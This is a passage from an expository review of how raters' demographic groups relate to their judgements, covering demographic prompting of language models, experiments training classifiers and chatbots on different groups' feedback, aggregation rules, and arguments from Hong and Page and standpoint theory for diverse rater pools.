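The measures could account for some of the disagreement. Macro F1 gives no credit for a near miss, so if a rater chose 5, predicting 4 is as bad as predicting 1. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual rating, so it improves even when predictions move only slightly closer. Most group differences are a fraction of a point, so they would rarely change the predicted category.

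DEM-MoE uses each rater's identity as well as the rater's groups, and in four of the five datasets between 85% and 92% of the raters in the test had also appeared in training. The overlap was only 40% on the toxicity data, where DEM-MoE had its best result, so that result can't come entirely from having trained on the same raters. But Jury Learning, one of the models it beat there, also used the text, the rater's identity and the rater's groups, so differences in design and training must explain DEM-MoE's advantage over that model.

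Xu and colleagues also found that the gate used different experts for different groups, most clearly for race on the politeness task. This is weak evidence that the groups judge differently, since the training objective included a term that encouraged specialisation. Shuffling the group labels, as in the 2023 experiment, while leaving the rest of DEM-MoE unchanged would be a cleaner test of how much the labels contribute.

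### Groups may matter more for some texts

A rater's group can be a poor predictor of their judgements on average and still be informative about particular texts. For example, women and men might agree about most insults but disagree about sexist ones. If sexist insults are a small part of the dataset, the overall difference between women's and men's ratings will be close to zero.

Maurer and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern in four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language. Their regression included raters' characteristics, features of the texts and combinations of these, and it pushed small or uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN and in a collection of hate speech ratings, no group category kept an effect on its own, but some combinations did. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In the hate speech data, older raters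 gave lower scores than younger ones among strong conservatives but higher scores among strong liberals, a difference that averaging over politics would hide.

Searching thousands of combinations also turns up chance associations. One surviving effect linked Hindu raters to texts full of slang and misspellings. Maurer and colleagues found that such texts had by chance gone to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

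They also divided the raters of the D3 comments into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half the surviving effects appeared in both. The only characteristic that had an effect on its own in both halves was concern for care, which is a moral belief rather than a group category.

In the toxicity data, two answers predicted ratings in all three subsets tested: whether the rater was personally fine with seeing the comment, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Either would be hard to use for recruitment, because raters can't answer these questions before reading the comment, and wanting a comment removed is already close to calling it toxic.

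### Telling a model to answer as a group member

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. Demographic prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from particular groups, such as "a Black woman with a college degree". If this worked, a developer could add the views of missing groups without recruiting anyone.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested it on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the five possible ratings with the spread of ratings from real people in the group. Their similarity score depends on how much probability must move, and how far along the scale, to make the two match. It is 1 for a perfect match and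 0 when all the model's probability is at one end of the scale and all the human ratings are at the other.

With no profile in the prompt, most models came closest to White raters and to raters with a college degree. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that four smaller models diverged more from some demographic groups than from others. A model without a profile is therefore not a neutral substitute for the public.

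Adding a profile moved base models, which have only learned to predict text, closer to every group on average. But it moved instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and are the kind used in chatbots, closer to White raters and men and away from Black raters, Asian raters and women. These declines were largest for offensiveness, where similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074.

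The next table shows how far each group's ratings actually differed from the average of all raters, and how far the group's profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are in points on the five-point scale, converted from the published figures.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from profile |
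|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The profile for women failed most clearly. Women rated comments almost exactly as offensive as the average rater did, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its offensiveness score by 0.16 points. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this increase as reflecting a stereotype that women take more offence. The profile for Asian raters shifted the model's politeness scores in the wrong direction.

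The result for Black raters is harder to interpret. The models shifted their scores in the right direction but about 50% too far. Similarity to Black raters' judgements fell by almost as much as the scores rose, which suggests that the models were already rating comments as more offensive than Black raters did. If so, even raising the scores by the correct 0.21 points would have moved them further from those judgements. Some of the harm would therefore come from starting scores that were too high rather than from a false assumption about the group.

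Demographic prompting can also look better than it is when a model's ratings are inaccurate to begin with. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, so almost any increase brought their scores closer to human ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness scores in the direction of the group's real difference. The base models improved on offensiveness for a similar reason, since their scores started too high and the profiles lowered them.

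Larger models matched human ratings better overall, but size made no difference to how much a profile helped. Whether this holds for commercial systems larger than 70 billion parameters is unknown.

### More detailed profiles

A fuller description might work better because it rules out more of the people the model should not be imitating. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and can be read like alpha.

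The benefit of adding a profile depended heavily on the task. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three attributes in the profile. Qwen's score rose from 0.157 with no profile to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion, and Mistral's rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five did best with no profile, and adding race cut Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252. The full set of attributes was never the best choice.

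These comparisons favour short profiles to some extent. The toxicity data had eight attributes, which makes 8 profiles with one attribute, 28 with two and 56 with three, but only one with all eight. Kamruzzaman and colleagues reported the best score at each length, and the best of 56 noisy scores will usually beat a single score even if the extra attributes do no harm. This can't be the whole explanation, because there are 70 profiles with four attributes and none gave the best toxicity result for the four models that benefited. Still, a developer who picks the winning combination from such a search should test it on new data before relying on it.

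The researchers also couldn't predict how much an attribute would help from how much it mattered for human raters. They calculated the correlation between the two for each combination of model and task, and none of the 25 correlations was statistically significant. Some were based on just five attributes, though, which is too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

Any extra detail in a prompt can change a model's answer, even if the detail is irrelevant. To check for this, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, gave GPT-4o and Claude profiles with a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour, as well as demographic ones. They observed notable effects of gender, race and age in the demographic prompts. These effects show that the model responds to the attribute, but not that it responds as people with that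 attribute do.

Some evidence is more positive. Xu and colleagues found that synthetic ratings from demographic prompts agreed moderately well with human ratings on their data. They used the synthetic ratings to fill gaps where a dataset had few raters from some groups. Whether this improved training depended on the dataset and on how they mixed synthetic and human ratings.

### Losing the variety inside a group

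A prompt could get every group's average right and still misrepresent the groups by making their members too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call this flattening, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite that work as a reason for caution about simulating people from their demographics.

In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, four women rated a comment that criticises politicians for telling women what they can do with their bodies. Two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a woman's profile put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". The four ratings show that women disagree about the comment, though they are too few to show what women in general think of it.

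Instruction-tuned models usually concentrate their answers like this. Across the study, they averaged 0.27 on a measure of spread that runs from 0 (all the probability on one rating) to 1 (probability divided evenly among the five ratings), compared with 0.92 for base models.

Flattening can make a weak group difference look strong. Suppose a model reproduced the 0.5-point gap from the earlier example exactly, but its answers had a standard deviation of only 0.2 within each group instead of 1.2. Group membership would then explain 61% of the variance in the synthetic ratings rather than 4%, and a random member of the higher group would outscore one from the lower group 96% of the time. A researcher with only the synthetic ratings would conclude that the two groups hardly overlap.

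## Does changing the pool change the trained model?

A developer choosing raters needs to predict whether a different mix of people would lead to a different model, but not what each person will say. The training arithmetic shows when the mix would change the model, and several research teams have tested this by training copies of a model on different groups' feedback.

### How the mix decides which output wins

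Suppose raters compare two outputs for the same prompt. In group A, 70% prefer output 1, and in group B only 10% do. If the pool is 80% A, the share of all raters who prefer output 1 is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The Bradley-Terry formula turns that 58% into a reward gap of $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32 in favour of output 1. In an evenly divided pool, the share for output 1 is only 40%, so the gap is about −0.41 and output 2 scores higher. This happens whenever A's share of the pool is below two-thirds, the point at which the outputs tie, because $0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$.

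Training then widens the difference. The last column below shows how often a fully trained model would choose output 1 over output 2 if it started with no preference between them and the drift penalty had a weight of 0.1.

| Group A's share of the pool | Raters who prefer output 1 | Reward gap | Model chooses output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
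| Two-thirds | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 | under 0.1% |

Going from the 80% pool to the even one moves the raters' vote by 18 points and the model's behaviour by 94.

Most of the group differences that researchers have measured are much smaller than this. Whether they matter depends on where the groups stand relative to an even split. If 62% of A and 56% of B prefer output 1, it wins in every possible mix, and the choice of pool only moves the reward gap between 0.24 and 0.49. If 52% of A and 46% of B prefer it, the favourite again flips when A makes up two-thirds of the pool, although the groups differ by only six points. But a pool that is 80% A gives a reward gap of only 0.03, and the model would choose output 1 just 58% of the time. Changing the pool decisively reverses the model's behaviour only where the groups lean clearly in opposite directions.

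A single reward model hides such a split, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 pool. The model trained on the 80% pool picks the favourite of new raters from the same mix 58% of the time. That figure combines 70% for group A and 10% for group B, but a developer can separate them only by keeping a record of who gave which rating.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions that existing reward models favour with those of demographic groups, and found that the models were poorly aligned with several groups. Prompting a reward model to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix this. It is hard to say whether the raters were responsible. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American language in reward models, notes that little is publicly known about the raters behind many popular preference datasets.

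### Toxicity classifiers trained on different pools

Researchers first ran the experiment on classifiers, which score text instead of writing it. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) set up three American rater pools: one of African Americans, one of LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments, many of which mentioned Black or LGBTQ people.

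On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were slightly lower than the LGBTQ pool's (0.957 times as high) and not significantly different from the African American pool's. But on about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the two pools' means were equal.

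Goyal and colleagues recommend specialised pools for comments that mention identity groups, partly on this evidence. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an average of five ratings is noisy. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two pools' averages would differ by at least a point on about 11% of comments by chance alone. Comments about identity may also divide people within every pool. Comparing two control pools would have shown how much pools drawn from the same group disagree.

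The screening may have worked in the opposite direction, by making the pools more alike. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. But the researchers left ambiguous questions about the two identity groups out of the test.

They then trained one classifier on each pool's ratings and tested all three on the same material. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

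| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, the source of the training comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' judgements did best on two test sets and worst on Civil Comments, where the one trained on African American raters' judgements did best. Each score measures agreement with whoever labelled that test set, so the scores don't show whose idea of toxicity is right. Each pool had only one classifier, so some of the variation could also be due to chance in training.

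The more informative differences were in how the classifiers treated harmless comments about particular groups. In this study, at least, raters from one minority group couldn't replace raters from another. Compared with the control classifier, the one trained on LGBTQ raters' judgements was better at ranking harmless comments containing "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim" as less toxic than toxic comments that didn't use those words. The one trained on African American raters' judgements did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer".

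In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on judgements of fairness. They showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, and asked whether a moderator could fairly delete one and keep the other. Classifiers trained on answers from different groups of raters behaved differently, but the classifier trained on a group's answers did not usually predict that group best. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group's answers the classifier was trained on.

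One possible reason is that any classifier can easily predict a group whose members nearly always give the most common answer. In the regression table in *Whose Preferences?*, older raters did choose the most common answer (that the two comments deserve equal treatment) somewhat more often, although the accompanying text states the reverse. The finding means that adding a group's ratings may change a model without improving its predictions of that group's judgements.

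### Chatbots trained on one group's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to models that write replies. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. To get plenty of objectionable material, the researchers used a model without safety filters to write the replies, sometimes telling it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

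The differences between the groups' ratings are smaller than they sound. Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If 30% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 26% of men would. The evidence for the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness is also weaker than for the others. The researchers published 70 coefficients across the five qualities. With a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over all of them, that difference (p = 0.01) would no longer be significant, but the differences between men and women on toxicity and between Black and White raters on emotional awareness would still be.

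Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each copy on one group's ratings. When comparing two groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. DPO needs pairs of replies, so they treated higher-rated replies as preferred and lower-rated ones as rejected. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware or not.

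| Groups compared | How the raters differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative and liberal | Conservatives' odds of a higher emotional-awareness rating were 27% higher | Models trained on conservatives' ratings scored 0.049 lower on emotional awareness |
| Black and White | Black raters' odds of a higher emotional-awareness rating were 44% higher | Models trained on Black raters' ratings scored 0.046 lower on emotional awareness |
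| Male and female | Men's odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower | Models trained on men's ratings scored 0.035 higher on toxicity |

All three differences between models were statistically significant. On emotional awareness, a difference of 0.049 means that about five more replies in every hundred pass.

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the same models before training. That is about seven times the difference between training on men's feedback and training on women's. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the gaps between groups are more than half as large as that increase. Each comparison is between a pool drawn entirely from one group and a pool drawn entirely from another, so going from 50% women to 60% would probably have a much smaller effect.

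Changing the training algorithm had a larger effect than changing the rater group. When the researchers trained on both qualities together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (its "groups" are batches of outputs, not people) lowered it by 0.020.

The differences between groups did not carry over from one quality to another. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity. However, training on the whole pool's emotional-awareness ratings also reduced toxicity by about 0.146, even though that training set contained no toxicity ratings.

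Ali and colleagues describe the effects as consistent across the seven models, but this is weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would give, because all seven models learned from the same raters. If the White raters who happened to take part, or the replies they happened to see, made unusually good training data, every model would have benefited. The published p-values account for variation within and between models, but not for chance differences in who signed up.

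That luck could have a large effect. The study's 138 Black raters gave 690 emotional-awareness ratings, so the matching set from White raters can have been no larger. Each person saw five replies chosen at random, so the two groups' training sets also contained different replies. Splitting the White raters into random halves and training a model on each would show how much two models differ when their raters come from the same group.

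### Why would generous raters produce a lower-scoring model?

Black and conservative raters found more emotional awareness in the replies, yet models trained on their ratings showed less of it, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between models to demographic groups judging harm and emotional quality "fundamentally" differently. "Fundamentally" is a strong word, given that members of the same group often disagreed. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha within each group ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black raters.

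Part of the puzzle may come from treating a high rating as a high standard. DPO learns from rankings, and raters can score more generously without changing how they rank responses, so the higher ratings give no reason to expect a more emotionally aware model. They also don't explain why the model was less aware. There are several possible explanations, but the experiment didn't test any of them directly.

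Generous ratings might have taught the models less, because if a rater gives most replies a 4 or a 5, the preferred and rejected replies in a training pair may hardly differ. But emotional-awareness training normally lowered toxicity too, so weaker training should have left the models trained on Black raters' feedback more toxic than the others, and toxicity did not differ significantly. These models weren't generally less capable either. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, they scored higher than their counterparts trained on White raters' feedback in four of the seven cases.

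Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness more like White and liberal raters do. A model could then improve by Black raters' standards and still score lower. The researchers checked the judge by having two experts assess 50 replies, and reported 85% agreement. The 15% disagreement is three times the size of the gaps between models. Random errors would mostly average out over many replies, but a consistent bias towards one group's taste would not, and two experts are too few to detect such a bias.

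The groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers equalised the number of ratings but do not describe matching the groups on country, age or politics. If most of the Black raters were American and many of the White raters German, the comparison would partly be between countries.

A direct test would be to have Black and White raters compare replies from both models without being told which model wrote which. If each group preferred the model trained on its own feedback, the difference in AI scores would most likely reflect a bias in GPT-4o-mini's scoring. This matters in practice because a developer who took the AI scores at face value would recruit only White, liberal and female raters, while Ali and colleagues argue for the opposite.

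### Feedback sorted by party

A more recent experiment avoids some of these problems. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes pairs of models that started as identical copies. In each pair, one model learned from Democratic feedback and the other from Republican feedback, on the same questions and the same candidate answers, so only the politics of the feedback differed. The researchers then asked both models 160 survey questions that had not appeared in training and on which the parties' supporters are far apart.

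The copies diverged in all three model families, though by different amounts and in different ways, and the wording of the prompt had some influence. Across repeated runs, answers moved on average towards the party that supplied the feedback, though not every individual answer did.

Stronger training on the preferences made the copies differ more, as expected from the reward arithmetic. In the earlier example, with a drift penalty of 0.1, the model gave output 1 in 96% of cases with the 80% pool and 2% with the even pool. A penalty of 0.5 would keep the model closer to its starting point, and the figures would be 66% and 31%. The same change of pool can therefore have a large or small effect depending on a setting unrelated to the raters.

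The experiment did not include pairs of copies trained separately on the same political mix. Two such copies would also differ somewhat, so part of the measured distance may be training noise. But noise would be unlikely to consistently move each copy towards the party that trained it, so this is the clearest evidence so far that the make-up of the pool can shape a model's answers. The finding is limited by the choice of questions, which are the ones most likely to show a political effect. The effect would presumably be weaker on a request for help with a spreadsheet.

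Commercial training might already have a similar effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The base models are near the American political centre, while the trained versions are close to people who identify as strong Democrats. However, developers also add example answers, rules about what to refuse and guidelines for raters during this training, any of which could shift a model's politics even if the raters matched the electorate.

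### Does it help to keep every rating?

Developers also have to decide what to do when raters disagree. Ali and colleagues tested five aggregation rules, which turn several judgements of one item into a training signal. Each reply had 3.1 toxicity ratings on average. The table shows how much toxicity fell after training under each rule, and approximately how many labels each rule leaves, as calculated from the published totals.

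| Rule | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement contains information that majority voting discards, and they conclude that inclusive methods make models safer.

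The result for averaging suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the benefit may come from reducing noise, since both rules use every rater's score. Averaging removes disagreement, because scores of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three scores of 3 do. Yet it achieved 95% of the reduction with about a third as many labels, and the researchers found the two rules comparable. Repeating the test with raters from a single group would help check this explanation, because averaging should help just as much there if noise is the reason.

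Majority vote is also a poor fit for these data because three raters using a five-point scale often produce no majority. If they score a reply 1, 4 and 5, the rule picks one of those scores at random. All three would differ 48% of the time if they chose among the five scores independently and evenly. Two raters who disagree are always tied. The "vote" is therefore often one randomly chosen rater's opinion, which would explain why it did barely better than deliberately using one rater's score. The rule might do much better on yes-or-no questions, where three raters always produce a majority.

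The weak result for unanimous replies could also be due to a lack of training data. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so only about 260 of the 1,761 replies were left to train on. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity yields fewer examples. They equalised the amount of data when comparing groups and training algorithms, but don't mention doing so when comparing aggregation rules. Training a model on 260 ratings picked at random from the full set would show how much of the shortfall comes from having so little data.

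The same problem affects their test of rating scales, in which a five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242 and a yes-or-no version by 0.198. The researchers made the yes-or-no version by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so its ratings were fewer as well as coarser.

Even the model that learned from all 5,475 ratings doesn't reflect the raters' disagreement, because DPO still favours whichever output wins. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training against a single reward model tends to make a model's outputs more alike. Ali and colleagues also tested with a setting that makes a model give the same reply to a prompt every time, so it could not have given the majority's preferred reply usually and a minority's occasionally.

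## Why might a more diverse pool give better feedback?

Changing the pool can change a model, but a more diverse pool won't necessarily make the model better. Many people favour diverse pools because they think it is fair for everyone a system affects to have a say in it. Others argue that the people in a diverse pool collectively know more. If they are right, even a developer who cared only about accurate feedback would have a reason to recruit a diverse pool.

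Fleisig and colleagues point out that some rating tasks have no correct answer, either because the instructions are too vague or because reasonable people who understand them still disagree. For example, no pool of raters can be more accurate than another about which of two jokes is funnier. But many ratings combine a question of fact with a question of value. Whether a comment is hateful depends partly on what its words mean to the people who use and hear them, and partly on how much hostility a website should allow. Raters can be wrong about the meaning, but they are less likely to be if they know how those people understand the words.

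Raters' knowledge also varies in tasks that most people regard as objective. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives the example of clinical data, which medical experts can disagree about for good reasons.

### Mistakes that cancel out

The simplest argument is statistical. When raters make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels many of them, but it can't remove a mistake that all the raters share. Suppose $n$ raters share a bias $b$ and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected squared error of their average score is

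$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

In the earlier example of two groups rating a chatbot's reply, the group averages differed by 0.5 points and the standard deviation inside each group was 1.2. Suppose the correct score is halfway between the group averages. Six raters from one group then share a bias of 0.25, and the expected squared error of their average rating is $0.0625 + 0.24$, or about 0.30. With three raters from each group, the biases cancel and the error is 0.24. Adding two more raters from the same group to the one-group panel would help about as much as mixing the groups, since it would reduce the error to $0.0625 + 0.18$, or about 0.24.

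Adding raters reduces only the second term, random variation. A mixed pool of 24 people has an expected squared error of 0.06, which is lower than a one-group pool of any size can reach. Mixing therefore matters more for a large training set, where random variation mostly averages out but shared bias remains, than for the few people who judge a single item.

The result depends on where the correct score lies. If one group's average is exactly right, adding the other group makes the pool worse. A developer who doesn't know which group is right can still reduce the risk of a large bias by mixing them. Choosing one group by coin toss gives a bias of 0 or 0.5, so the average squared bias is 0.125. An even mix always has a bias of 0.25, so its squared bias is 0.0625.

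### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to think alike.

They began with a computer simulation of 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11). It checked the solutions that many steps ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three checks led to an improvement. The next team member started from that point, and the team continued until no member could improve the result.

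In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working alone, and ten chosen at random averaged 85.6. But over 50 trials, teams of randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53, while teams of the best solvers averaged 92.56. The best solvers often had numbers in common, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. Let $V(x)$ be the value of solution $x$, let $x^*$ be the best solution, and let $\phi(x)$ be the place where solver $\phi$ stops after starting at $x$. They assume that:

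- no solver ends up worse off, so $V(\phi(x)) \geq V(x)$
- the problem is hard, so every solver sometimes fails to reach $x^*$
- the solvers are diverse, so for every $x$ other than $x^*$, at least one solver would move away from it
- a single type of solver has the best average performance

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers $N_1 < N$ such that $N_1$ solvers drawn at random outperform the best $N_1$ of $N$ solvers drawn at random. The proof relies on drawing the same type of solver more than once. A large enough random team will contain every type, so it can get stuck only at $x^*$. If $N$ is much larger still, the best $N_1$ solvers will all be copies of the best type, which sometimes gets stuck elsewhere.

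In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs a further condition that no two solutions have equal value, because otherwise a solver could move away from a solution without improving on it. She illustrates the corrected proof with six types of solver and a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every type, while ten thousand will almost certainly include the best type at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of one solver. All six types together unsurprisingly outperform one type, and an employer choosing among real applicants can't hire fifty copies of the same person.

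Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, so she credited the random teams' success to randomness rather than diversity.

Other researchers have rejected parts of this critique. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, considers most of Thompson's criticisms mistaken or irrelevant but finds her discussion of randomness valuable. Daniel Singer disputes her point about randomness too, arguing in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity explains the result. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that some kinds of diverse team regularly beat random ones. It also repeats the original comparison on 1,000 random problems with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of the time.

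However, Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the type of problem. In the original simulation, the value of one solution was unrelated to the values of its neighbours, so the best solvers on one problem were no more likely than others to do well on the next. When the researchers gave neighbouring solutions similar values, some solvers did well on many problems, and teams of these experts typically beat more diverse teams. Rating seems closer to this second case, since someone who judges one medical answer well will probably judge the next one well too.

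Later critics have gone further. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), Romaniega offers a counterpart theorem in which ability beats diversity. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability but conclude that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when.

Hong and Page's model also covers only functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Its solvers have no gender, race or politics. Hong and Page find it plausible that identity affects how people approach problems, but they don't model the link. A developer who cites their result to support recruiting by demographic group would need separate evidence that the groups approach the particular task differently.

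### From problem solving to votes

Most raters judge items alone and a developer combines their answers, whereas Hong and Page's solvers build on one another's work. Keuschnigg and Ganser (2017), in *Crowd Wisdom Relies on Agents' Ability in Small Groups*, simulated this kind of aggregation. Large diverse groups beat equally large groups of similar, highly able members. In groups of fewer than about 16, diversity was key when the group averaged numerical estimates but mattered much less when it voted, and individual ability remained crucial. Rating panels usually have fewer than 16 members, so these results favour diversity more for a panel that averages five-point scores than for one that votes on whether a reply is safe.

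Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, analyses votes on questions with exactly one correct option. His voters sometimes follow an "opinion leader" instead of their own judgement, and he calls a group more diverse if its members do so less often. Let $\pi$ be the chance of following the leader, and $\Delta p$ the margin by which voters, left to themselves, are more likely to approve the correct option than a wrong one. Reducing $\pi$ by $\varepsilon$ improves the group's guaranteed minimum chance of success at least as much as raising $\Delta p$ by $\lambda$ if

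$$\varepsilon \geq \frac{\lambda(1-\pi)}{1+\Delta p}$$

When the competence margin $\Delta p$ is 0.4 and the chance $\pi$ of following the leader is 10%, cutting $\pi$ to about 3.6% helps as much as raising $\Delta p$ to 0.5.

A demographically varied pool of raters can still make closely correlated errors. The developer's instructions may be the closest thing raters have to an opinion leader, and if the instructions contain a mistake, everyone who follows them will make it, whatever their background. Screening raters by how often they agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could have a similar effect.

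### What people learn by disagreeing

A group may contain the right information and still fail to use it. Fazelpour and Fleisher review research suggesting that people in socially similar groups overestimate how much they all know and agree, so they ask and share less. They also feel more pressure to conform. In mixed groups, people expect differences, so they share information more thoroughly and prepare for disagreement.

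Open disagreement also helps, because people who disagree expect reasons from each other, look for evidence for their own side and examine the other side's evidence more closely. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite evidence that groups that disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. But Hong and Page warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust, and Fazelpour and Fleisher think the benefits depend on a culture where people feel able to speak up.

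Raters who work alone get none of these benefits, however diverse the pool. Suppose one of five raters notices that an AI answer could reveal someone's identity if combined with another public dataset. If the five discussed the answer, she could explain the danger in a sentence and persuade the others, but in an ordinary rating task they would outvote her.

González Barman and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave the InstructGPT raters a chat room, but describe it as a place for answering questions rather than debating ratings. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that developers could get some of the benefit without live discussion by asking raters to justify their judgements and showing those justifications to others. This would take more time per item, so it makes most sense where a missed problem would be serious.

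### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy and social science, gives a reason to seek out particular people rather than variety in general. Marx thought workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted this idea, arguing that women's work could likewise be the basis for a better understanding of male power. Sandra Harding, Patricia Hill Collins, Alison Wylie and Kristen Intemann developed the theory in different ways. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarise standpoint theorists' shared views as three theses.

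According to the situated knowledge thesis, what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. Their situation affects what evidence they encounter and the concepts and skills they use to interpret it. For example, a hate-speech rater who has often heard a harmless-looking phrase used as a taunt may recognise it at once, but a rater who has never heard it used that way might miss it.

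According to the achievement thesis, people gain a standpoint by reflecting together on the oppression a group faces and by resisting it. Members of the group are more likely to do this, but membership alone is not enough, and others can join them. If this is right, recruiting more Black women to rate hate speech may not add the relevant knowledge, because some may never have had the chance to develop it. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups. The difference between belonging to a group and having a standpoint also matters to the debate about essentialism.

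According to the epistemic advantage thesis, people who have achieved a standpoint often know more about certain subjects than people who haven't. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman who recognises that "Strong Black Woman", which sounds like praise, can be a harmful stereotype. Concepts such as misogynoir, prejudice directed specifically at Black women, help her notice patterns that others miss.

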